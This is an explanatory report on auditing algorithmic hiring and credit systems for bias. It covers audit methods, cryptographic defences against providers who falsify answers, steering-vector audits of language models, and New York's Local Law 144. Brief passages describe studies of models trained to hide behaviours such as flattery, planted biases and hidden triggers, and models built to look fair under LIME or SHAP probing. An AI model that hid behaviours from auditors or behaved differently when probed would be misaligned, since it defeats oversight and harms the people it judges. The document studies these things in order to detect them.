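Hospitals, employers and campaign groups each have some realistic cases, but usually too few for a reliable audit, and they may not be allowed to share them. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), each participant queries the system with its own cases and shares only how many people are in each group and how many of them received the positive result. Adding up these counts gives the same answer as one large audit of all the cases, which averaging the participants' separate estimates would not do, because their cases may differ greatly. In one simulation with 20 participants and very uneven data, many of the separate estimates showed the disparity in the wrong direction.

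Pooling creates a new risk that a participant secretly working for the provider could submit false counts. The researchers' system, Auditopus, collects the counts in rounds and compares each participant's latest counts with its own earlier ones. An honest participant draws from the same pool of cases each time, so its figures should stay fairly consistent. The system gives less weight to figures that change more than chance would explain. It does not penalise a participant for differing from the others, as an honest hospital with unusual patients might.

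Biswas and colleagues tested Auditopus on a Llama model that identified occupations from biographies, with 20 honest participants and between one and 19 dishonest ones. The true gaps between men and women were 27, 15 and 6 points, and the permitted gap was 5. With no defence against dishonest participants, the model wrongly passed as fair in 97 per cent of runs. Taking the median of the participants' rates, a standard way to limit outliers' influence, reduced this to 24 per cent, and Auditopus reduced it to 3 per cent. All of Auditopus's failures involved the 6-point gap, where false passes reached 20 per cent with 19 dishonest participants.

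These results depend on the assumptions that someone vets the participants, that the dishonest ones do not coordinate with each other, and that the provider cannot distinguish the participants' queries from normal use. The audits also took many queries. For the two larger gaps, the honest participants together queried the model on all of its roughly 95,000 healthcare biographies. Because every model tested was unfair, the experiments do not show how often Auditopus would wrongly judge a fair model unfair, or whether a rival could cause that with false counts.

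#### Using what the auditor already knows

An auditor who knows roughly how an honest system should answer can look for answers that differ. Godinot and colleagues cite work by Jade Garcia Bourrée and others showing that this knowledge can expose manipulation, as long as the provider does not know exactly what the auditor knows. This protection weakens if the auditor relies on a public dataset that the provider can also consult.

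An auditor may know in advance only that a system should treat similar cases alike. In a second version of ALeBi, the auditor replaces each query with several similar ones and accepts the most common answer. Ajarra and Basu proved that this works if falsified answers and genuine differences between the similar cases together affect fewer than half of the responses. When they set the chance of falsification at 40 per cent in a test on COMPAS data, the average error in the estimated disparity rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, though the test consisted of five runs on a simple linear model.

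If the provider falsifies 40 per cent of its answers, the formula in the proof calls for about 530 answers to each question in a 1,000-question audit to guarantee the result at a 95 per cent confidence level. Fewer may be enough in practice. The method offers no protection if the provider falsifies most of its answers, or if the system really does treat similar people very differently, which may be what the auditor is trying to find out.

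#### Commitments and proofs

Cryptography can stop a provider from tailoring its answers to the auditor's choice of cases. In the protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose, the auditor and provider first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which commits it to its answers without revealing them. The auditor then selects some of the cases and retrieves their answers through private information retrieval, which prevents the provider from learning which cases were selected. Some of the selected cases are checks, for which the auditor already has the system's genuine answer from another source.

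The provider can't change its answers after committing to them, and it doesn't know which ones the auditor will read. To be confident of passing, a dishonest provider would have to alter answers throughout the candidate set, which makes it more likely that a check will expose the changes. In simulations where the auditor read half of the candidate set, the estimated chance of detection with race in the COMPAS data rose from 68 to 90 per cent with 50 checks, and from 11 to 21 per cent with five. These figures assume that each check has an 80 per cent chance of going unrecognised.

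The improvement may be smaller in practice, because the calculation assumes that a dishonest provider alters enough answers to be confident of passing. A provider willing to risk failing could alter fewer and would be harder to catch. Small groups also remain poorly protected. In a set of social media posts where one group made up about 8 per cent of the cases, 50 checks raised the chance of detection only from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent.

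The audit takes few resources to run. The provider has to label more cases than the auditor will read, and a retrieval took between about a thousandth of a second and 3.6 seconds, depending on the size of the database. It is harder to get a candidate set that represents the system's real users and a supply of genuine answers to use as checks. Without those checks, the commitment shows only that the answers did not change during the audit, not that customers receive the same ones.

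Zero-knowledge proofs let a provider prove a statement about a model, such as that its selection rates meet a standard on certain data, without disclosing the model or the data. Godinot and colleagues describe versions that cover the training of decision trees and others that cover the data a system receives while in use. The second kind is more useful to an auditor who suspects that a provider shows inspectors a fairer model than the one it uses. Both kinds need the provider's active cooperation and can take a lot of computation. Secure hardware can also run the audit inside a protected part of a processor, but the auditor then has to trust the chip's maker.

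## What outputs cannot explain

Honest answers and a large enough sample can show that a system favours one group, but they may not show why. Suppose an employer uses a screening tool to fill packing jobs and interviews 60 per cent of the men who apply and 45 per cent of the women. Ability doesn't explain the gap, because the men and women are equally able to do the work. The table lists five faults that could. Several adapt examples from *Accountable Algorithms*, by Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), and *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, by the legal scholar Pauline Kim (2017).

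| Fault | What happened | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed data | The tool learned from past staff, few of whom were women, so it judges women less accurately | Collect more data on women |
| Bad target | The tool predicts physical strength, but the job mostly needs dexterity | Predict something else |
| Proxy | The tool rewards long service in the last job, which is less common among women because some left to have children | Replace the input |
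| Threshold | The employer set the cut-off at a score that more men than women reach | Move the cut-off |
| Human use | The tool recommends men and women equally, but recruiters reject more of the women | Change how recruiters work |

A black-box audit can identify some of these. If the records include both the tool's recommendation and the final decision for each applicant, the auditor can see whether the gap appears before or after the recruiters step in. If the tool returns scores, the auditor can recalculate the gap at every cut-off. An auditor who can send queries can lengthen an applicant's last job from two years to six, change nothing else, and see whether the score rises. A rise would show that the tool gives higher scores for long service, but not whether long service predicts good packing.

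It is much harder to tell how the tool came to have its rule. Suppose two tools mark women down by the same amount. One learned from the ratings of biased supervisors, and the other from accurate measurements of workers' output at a firm where, to use one of Kim's examples, sexual harassment made it harder for women to work. The tools could answer every possible query identically, so no number of queries would distinguish them. But they need different repairs, because better performance ratings would fix the first tool but not the second. The outputs would also look the same if a developer had built in either fault on purpose, which Kroll and colleagues call "masking".

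An auditor can sometimes find a badly chosen target without inspecting the model, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the health algorithm, but the auditor must know what the target is and have a separate measure of the real goal.

Choosing a repair also means comparing the tool with models that may not exist yet. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes research on finding less discriminatory alternatives, including a method that searches for the model with the smallest gap in error rates among those that perform well enough. Training or calculating those candidate models takes data and computing power that an auditor with only query access does not have.

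### Whether black-box access is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need white-box and outside-the-box access for close scrutiny. Cathy O'Neil, whose company does black-box audits, replied to the paper's five main objections in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on her blog, mathbabe.

| Objection to black-box audits | O'Neil's reply |
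|---|---|
| Auditors can try only a few of the possible inputs and must guess which ones matter | She uses all the historical data she can get, which show how the system treated real people |
| Auditors can't study a system's components separately | True, but an audit decides whether something is going wrong, and finding out where is a job for the people who fix it |
| A system can pass statistical tests and still reason in a biased way | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
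| Black-box explanations are often unreliable | True, because explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense" |
| Black-box audits give little help with repairs | True, but an auditor who is also paid for repairs has a reason to find problems, or only fixable ones |

O'Neil accepts that three of the five objections are true but denies that they are faults in an audit, so much of the dispute is about what an audit is for. The two sides also have different evidence in mind. Casper and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to design inputs and observe the outputs. O'Neil works mainly from records of past decisions, which companies provide voluntarily or because regulators compel them to, and few outsiders have access to such records.

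The harms also differ. Casper and colleagues are concerned partly with rare failures in powerful general-purpose models, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, or a dangerous ability that reappears after a little more training. Such a failure may not appear in the historical data. A hiring disparity is an average over hundreds or thousands of decisions, so historical data are well suited to finding it.

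They do disagree about a system that passes its tests for the wrong reasons. O'Neil's position is reasonable as long as the tool and the people it judges stay the same. But a tool that penalises career breaks could pass at an employer where few applicants have had one, and then disadvantage women at a second employer. When a reader of her blog worried that a system might pass its tests with an underlying problem unfixed, O'Neil answered that any system needs constant monitoring, even one that people think they understand. This is good advice, but monitoring detects the disparity only after the tool has turned people away. An auditor who found the penalty beforehand could warn the second employer.

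O'Neil also calls "understanding" an algorithm a misleading and unattainable goal, and says that even the people who write the code don't really understand it. Mobley's case supports her on the first step of a disparate impact claim. But understanding matters more in the later steps, when the employer has to justify the practice or the applicants look for a less discriminatory alternative.

Cen and Alur take a middle position and treat black-box access as the minimum. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure, and the model's "skeleton", meaning its design without its weights. Developers could build many different models from the same data, procedure or skeleton, so only the finished model shows how the system will treat people. Black-box tests also work on any model that takes the same kind of input, so an auditor can repeat a standard test after the developer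 changes the design.

Cen and Alur accept that outputs do not show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. In their example, Facebook's news feed ranking formula around 2017 gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. An outsider could have noticed angrier posts in people's feeds, but would have needed the formula to know that Facebook had chosen that weight. Even so, Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to everything, because an audit tailored to every detail of every system would be impossible to carry out widely.

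In two cases described in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), people suspected a problem before they had inside access, and that access then helped to establish it. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that its automatic photo cropping often favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter then released the code and offered prizes to outsiders who found biases in it, and both independent researchers and the company's own team confirmed the problem. In the Netherlands, concerns that an algorithm at DUO, the student finance agency, was unfair led to external audits. DUO supplied data and documents, and the auditors found that the algorithm had a discriminatory effect.

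Companies have reasons to resist giving auditors more access, including the risk that an auditor leaks a valuable model. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors work at the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or run their analyses through an interface that prevents them from copying the model's weights. When Google lobbied on the European Union's AI Act in 2021, it asserted that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. Their most modest recommendation is that auditors state in every audit what access they had. This would be useful even to people who side with O'Neil, because readers could then tell which faults the auditor could have found.

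### Changing a concept inside the model

Casper and colleagues surveyed white-box techniques but did not set out a procedure for a bias audit. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) provides one for language models. The procedure changes the model's internal representation of gender while the text stays the same, whereas a matched-pair test changes a word that signals gender.

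As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. The researchers assume that a concept such as gender corresponds to a direction in these numbers, and they call this direction a steering vector. The audit has four steps:

1. Run the model on texts that signal gender to different degrees, and calculate the direction that best tracks the signal. The method weights each text by how strongly the model itself associates it with women or men.
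2. Remove explicit mentions of gender from the test cases.
3. Run each case, and at one layer replace whatever gender signal remains with a chosen amount, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2.
4. Fit a straight line to the model's decisions. Its slope is the sensitivity score, which should be close to zero if the model ignores gender.

If *h* is the model's activations for a case, *p* is the part of them that lies along the gender direction, *v* is the steering vector and λ is the chosen amount, step 3 replaces *h* with:

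h′ = h − p + λv

The researchers tried this on small models with public weights, including versions specialised for law, finance and medicine. They simulated four kinds of decision:

- **Criminal trials.** The model convicts or acquits a defendant, and chooses between a life sentence and death, when the only evidence is something the defendant said. The 500 pairs of statements are in African American Language, a dialect, and in the mainstream English of white Americans.
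- **Credit.** The model rates 1,000 German loan applicants as good or bad risks.
- **University admissions.** The model sees an applicant's grades, activities, recommendation letters and first name.
- **Medicine.** The model answers exam questions about patients whose gender or ethnicity varies.

Both the input-only and white-box tests found little bias in most models on admissions and medicine, which suggests that steering doesn't always produce a disparity. The credit results differed more. In the table, a negative figure means the model was less likely to rate women than men as bad risks. The first two columns give the difference between the groups in percentage points, and the last gives the sensitivity score for steering vectors from two different sets of texts.

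| Model | Gender stated in the text | Names given almost only to one sex | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 and −4.82 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 and −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 and −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 and −2.15 |

An auditor who only switched "male" to "female" would have seen little bias in Llama and bias in the opposite direction in Fin-Llama3, the finance model. For the other two models, stating the gender gave results fairly close to at least one of the steering scores. The test with names, which is also a black-box test, supports the steering result for Llama because it found a disparity that the plain gender label had missed. The researchers learned through white-box access that the model was sensitive to gender, and then showed this from outside by using better inputs.

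The sizes are not directly comparable. A sensitivity score of −5 means that moving λ by one unit, half its range, changes the predicted chance of a bad rating by 5 points. Real applications may signal gender more weakly, so the score does not predict the gap between real men and women. The score also has no pass mark, so the auditor has to decide how much sensitivity is negligible.

The trial results are harder to interpret. With Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, the conviction rate was 2.9 points higher for defendants who spoke African American Language. Steering towards the model's representation of Black speakers gave a score of 19.7 with one vector and 4.6 with another. When the prompt stated the speaker's race, the conviction rate was 14.7 points lower for Black speakers than for white speakers. With the other three models, the conviction rate was also lower for Black speakers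 when the prompt stated their race, by 6 to 14 points, although steering raised it.

Cyberey and colleagues consider their method more reliable because its two vectors never conflicted on the direction of racial bias in this task, whereas the black-box tests often did. They suggest that the models sometimes associate a sentence with a different group from the one on its label. Or stating a race may make the models more cautious. In that case both results could be right, and an auditor would need to know whether the real system receives a racial label, a transcript in dialect or neither. Consistency also doesn't prove that a vector measures only race. The first vector came from dialect texts, including tweets, so it may partly capture informal language.

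Steering changed the measured influence of the most important other inputs to the credit decision, such as credit history, by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stating the gender changed it by up to 0.02, and adding names by up to 0.07. However, the method needs access to the model's internals and does not identify the phrases in an application that trigger the bias, and some concepts may not correspond to a single direction.

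### Whether reading the internals helps

Steering intervenes in a model, but many interpretability tools only read its activations and describe them. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three such tools. An AI agent was given a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and had to predict whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. Their descriptions usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

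Running the edited prompts did identify causes. In 26 of 30 attempts, a model called Gemma misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts. Such an investigation costs about $1 to $2. The test excluded tools that intervene in the model, so it is not evidence against steering.

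*AuditBench* (2026) also supports black-box methods. It trained models to hide particular behaviours, such as flattery, and measured how often an AI auditor identified them. The auditor did best with black-box tools that organised its questioning. White-box tools raised its average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one type of model but made little difference on another.

These rankings may depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that, across 19 models with planted quirks, one simple tool for reading activations worked better on models whose general abilities had survived the training. They also planted three biases in medical models: towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating young patients aggressively and giving Asian patients low doses. The auditor's success again varied with how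 well the training had preserved the original model. A tool's record on planted biases is therefore uncertain evidence of how well it would find a bias a model learned from ordinary data.

### What feature-attribution explanations add

An auditor can also ask which inputs contributed to a particular score. Two common methods of feature attribution, LIME and SHAP, need only black-box access. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. SHAP divides the difference between one person's score and the average score among the inputs, according to how much each changes the score when combined with the others. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) proposes a similar analysis for text that measures how a model's output depends on each word or part of a word.

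Explanation methods such as SHAP can help auditors choose which inputs to test. If a hiring tool has 200 inputs and SHAP attributes a large share of the score to length of service, the auditor knows to vary that input in a matched test. But SHAP only describes how the model uses length of service. It doesn't show whether length of service is a proxy for sex or whether using it is fair.

Even an accurate explanation can suggest a fix that doesn't work. Suppose all of an employer's applicants from one college live in one postcode, and no other applicants live there. A tool that penalises the college and a tool that penalises the postcode would reject the same people. SHAP could correctly attribute the first tool's rejections to the college, but if the developer removed that input and retrained the tool, it could learn to use the postcode instead.

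A dishonest developer can also exploit these methods. The altered copies often look unlike real cases, so the developer can build a model that detects them and treats them fairly while discriminating against real people. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments on income and reoffending in which both LIME and SHAP gave fair-looking explanations of models that discriminated. It also cites a proof that detecting some such deceptions is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is sure to do it efficiently in every case. The auditor should therefore check an explanation against decisions about real people before relying on it.

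### Guarantees built into the system

Kroll and colleagues raised similar doubts about both transparency and auditing in 2017. In machine learning, published code often shows only how the system learns, not the rule it has learned. A black-box audit may find that two similar applicants got different results without showing whether the program contains a special exception, places them in different categories or is too sensitive to small differences.

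Their alternative is to design systems that can prove certain facts about their decisions. They concentrate on "procedural regularity", which means that the same rule applies to everyone and that the decision-maker fixed the rule before knowing whom it would affect. For each decision, the organisation publishes cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes, for the rule, the person's data and the result. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that applying the rule to the data gives that result, without revealing any of the three. If the person later sues, a court can order the organisation to reveal them.

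Such a system would answer some questions in a case like Mobley's. He could verify that the software had applied the same rule to him as to other applicants, and a court could examine the exact version that rejected him. But an employer can apply a discriminatory rule consistently to every applicant. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that proving a program matches its specification does not show that the specification is lawful or good policy.

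They also describe ways to build in fairness. One is to have the tool select some candidates at random and learn from how they perform, which resembles Bana's suggestion for hiring. If the tool has wrongly learned that women are weak candidates, the performance of women hired at random should correct the error. Kim replies that this works only when the measure of performance is sound. If biased supervisors rate the new recruits, or harassment hinders their work, the extra data will reinforce the tool's mistake. Employers would also have to hide from supervisors which recruits were chosen at random, and judges might refuse to release randomly chosen defendants.

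Another approach requires the system to treat similar people similarly. Kim points out that someone first has to measure similarity. A tool might compare applicants on "leadership" or "collegiality", and if biased managers supply those ratings, the tool will meet the requirement and still disadvantage women. She argues that the causes of bias often lie outside the code, so people have to examine the actual results of even a carefully designed system.

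Kim's position is closer to that of Kroll and colleagues than their papers' titles suggest. Kim agrees that an audit can't show exactly when or how discrimination arose, and that it is better to design for fairness from the start. Kroll and colleagues say their tools can work alongside auditing and that people should always be able to review fairness afterwards. The two papers disagree more sharply about whether US law allows an organisation to correct a disparity once it has found one. Kim has the stronger technical case where the concern is unequal results, because Kroll and colleagues' tools can prove only the properties someone thought to specify. Those tools are better for establishing what happened in an individual decision, which an audit of group averages cannot do.

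### What transparency, interpretability and accountability require

To be transparent, the employer hiring packers would need to go beyond publishing code and tell an auditor what the tool predicts, what data it learned from, where the employer set the cut-off and how often recruiters overrule it. Details that would reveal personal data or help applicants game the system can go to a regulator or court instead of the public.

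Interpretability requires an explanation that correctly predicts what would change a decision. If the vendor says length of service explains the gap between men's and women's scores, changing applicants' length of service should change their scores, and giving men and women the same length of service should close most of the gap. An auditor can measure a disparity without an explanation, but whoever repairs the tool will probably need one.

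Accountability is possible before an outsider has found the cause. It requires a reliable record of what the tool recommended and what the recruiters decided, a standard for judging the result, and someone with the power to demand an answer and impose consequences. Once an audit has established the gap, a regulator or court can require the vendor and the employer to explain it, because they control the training data, the settings and the hiring files. If the vendor and the employer blame each other, a record that links each recommendation to the final decision would show how much the tool and the recruiters each contributed.

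## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

An employer like the packing firm may never check for a gap between men and women unless it is required to. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. If the law covered the packing firm's tool, the firm would have to publish women's impact ratio of 0.75 and could then keep using the tool.

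### What the law requires

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend people who have applied for a job or are being considered for promotion. The job must be based at least part-time at an office in the city, or be a remote job attached to one. Under the final rules of 2023, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of staff.

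The law applies, for example, if an employer gives a tool's score 40 per cent of the weight and experience and a written test 30 per cent each, but generally not if the employer weights all three equally. Searching a database of CVs for people to invite is also exempt, because those people have not yet applied.

An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), DCWP's answers to common questions, explains that the agency does not approve auditors. A vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure it has been done.

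For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The median may be far from the employer's cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.25, but the law does not require the auditor to calculate it.

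The auditor must normally use records of real applicants. These may come from several employers and cover different kinds of job, though pooling them can hide a disparity at a single employer or in a single kind of job. An employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own records. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined statistical significance or set any standard for test data. Auditors may not infer applicants' race or sex, so they leave out people who did not state theirs and report how many they left out.

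The auditor may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In the city's worked example of a CV-screening tool, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American and Alaska Native women. They were 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could leave their ratio out. There is a statistical case for this, because selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. The published summary must still give the group's size and selection rate.

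Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. At least ten business days before using it, the employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and what characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the website is enough. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes a right to "opt out" by requesting another selection process. The notice must explain how to make that request, but the rules do not require the employer to offer an alternative.

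The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. DCWP's penalty schedule starts at $375, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023).

The law sets no passing score, and DCWP confirms that it does not require employers to take any particular action based on an audit's results. In another of the city's worked examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. That employer could publish the ratio and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Laws against discrimination would still apply, but a different agency, the City Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's anti-discrimination law.

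The law does not require auditors to examine age or disability, so a compliant audit of Workday's software could leave out the age disparity that Mobley alleges. It also does not require them to check whether a tool identifies good workers. A tool that picked applicants at random would tend to have excellent ratios, at least in large groups.

### Null compliance

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

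| Employers | Number | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for shops or warehouses. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice employers sent only to applicants.

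The researchers found no published audit for about 95 per cent of these employers, but that doesn't show that those employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may not use a screening tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the report somewhere obscure, or paid for an audit and kept the results private. Some of these are violations and some are not, and nobody outside the company can tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can't calculate what share of employers are breaking the law because they don't know how many it applies to.

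The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for New York jobs to comply with the law. Another employer in the study had published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was exempt. The number of published audits is therefore not a reliable count of the tools the law covers, either.

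Employers with poor audit results have a reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. A published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in such a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers may consider it safer to risk the fine. In *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), a companion study based on 16 interviews, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits under the law and then declined to publish them. Some also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Yet Wright and colleagues found that only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. One would expect so few if employers were withholding bad results, though good tools or bad measurements could also explain it.

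### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took six people hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. About 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published an audit. An industry report cited in the study found that over 98 per cent of those companies use software to manage applications, though much of that software may not be covered by the law.

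At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding of nine low ratios out of 386. A full audit has 23 ratios, so if 2 to 4 per cent of all ratios were low and spread at random, roughly 40 to 60 per cent of audits would contain at least one. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

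The reports often lacked the information a reader would need to interpret these figures:

- **Source of the data.** Three-quarters of the reports used real applicants' records and 16 per cent used test data. For the rest, the researchers could not tell. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report.
- **Job.** In 62 per cent of the audits, the researchers could not identify the position.
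- **Date of first use.** The law requires employers to disclose this, but it was missing for 86 per cent of the audits.
- **Applicants' race or sex.** In 83 per cent of the audits, this was unknown for some applicants. In several, it was unknown for far more people than it was known for.

Some of the test data had little to do with the tools. One auditor used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores, and another audit's test data gave every group the same selection rate. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include some results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. The pooling rules may allow this, but an applicant to Pfizer could easily think the figures describe Pfizer's own hiring.

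Gerchick and colleagues also calculated how much the missing group labels could matter. Take a group with *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and suppose that *x* applicants did not state their race. If all of those people belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two limits:

s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Suppose the tool selected 45 of 100 known applicants in the group, and the most-selected group's rate was 50 per cent. The published ratio is 0.9. If another 50 applicants did not state their race and all belonged to the group, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.6, if none of them was selected, to 1.27, if all were. On this assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios for which the researchers had the necessary figures could have been below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, because the people who did not answer are unlikely all to belong to one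 group. When the researchers instead spread them across groups in the same proportions as known applicants, 28 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though the researchers do not know how many actually were.

The team identified 11 auditors, three of which (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half of the reports. The auditors did not apply the rules consistently. No impact ratio should exceed 1, but 54 per cent of the audits contained at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could count as the most-selected group.

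Auditors and vendors also drew conclusions that their data could not support. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" even when it did not know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. One vendor wrote in a report that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening, but the report apparently did not state how many applicants were in each group.

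### The State Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's work in December 2025. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, and the Comptroller called the agency's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

DCWP had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. Both work for DCI, which sells such audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of this comparison matches DLA Piper's.

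The Comptroller blamed the difference partly on DCWP's failure to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. The 17 problems were only potential violations, and the count does not show how many companies were responsible. But DCWP had taken the 32 companies from lists compiled at Cornell and the ACLU, so all of them had published an audit. If the agency missed problems in these public documents, it was unlikely to find employers that had posted nothing.

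DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and its system for receiving them worked badly. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer alleged to be breaking the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), a company blog post, reports that there were 12 test calls, and that there were two real complaints in two years. Even a perfect helpline might not have produced many more complaints, because applicants who receive no notice are unlikely to know that a tool assessed them.

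The agency replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to give clearer instructions, train its staff, track complaints, consult the technology office and check that employers repeat their audits every year. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. What it declined matters more than what it accepted, because a better complaints system can do little about violations that applicants never see.

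Sources disagree about whether the law lets DCWP investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues say it gives the agency no power to do so. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed but that the agency rarely uses it. The Comptroller's reading seems better, because the law's text does not limit the agency to acting on complaints.

### Enforcement in 2026

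The agency has since gained a more active commissioner and more money. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over early in the year. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the agency's budget and staff, and it has a new Research and Analytics Division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November guide from the law firm WilmerHale. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. It also expects more complex investigations that depend on data, the kind of work the Comptroller found lacking.

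This greater capacity has not yet led to any publicly known fine under Local Law 144. The rules also appear unchanged. In August 2026, DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still stated that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023 and mentioned no amendment. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires further study of how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees.

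### Faults in the law and limits of audits

Groves and colleagues concluded that Local Law 144 had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The evidence supports that conclusion, but most of the failure comes from how the city wrote and enforced this law. Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small share of the problems they found to employers or auditors breaking the rules. An employer can comply and still publish an audit that contains almost no information about its own hiring.

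The pymetrics study is good evidence that the impact ratio is not the main problem. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact using the same ratio when they tested each position separately, but New York's rules would have let an auditor publish only the pooled figure. Requiring separate results for each employer and type of job, at the cut-off the employer uses, would make the audits much more informative. It would also leave fewer applicants in each group, so more results would be inconclusive.

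Null compliance also results from the law's design. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place. This would help, but an employer that considers itself exempt would still not register. The city could also require every large employer to declare what screening software it uses and explain any exemption it claims. DCWP could then check those explanations, and an employer could no longer avoid scrutiny by saying nothing.

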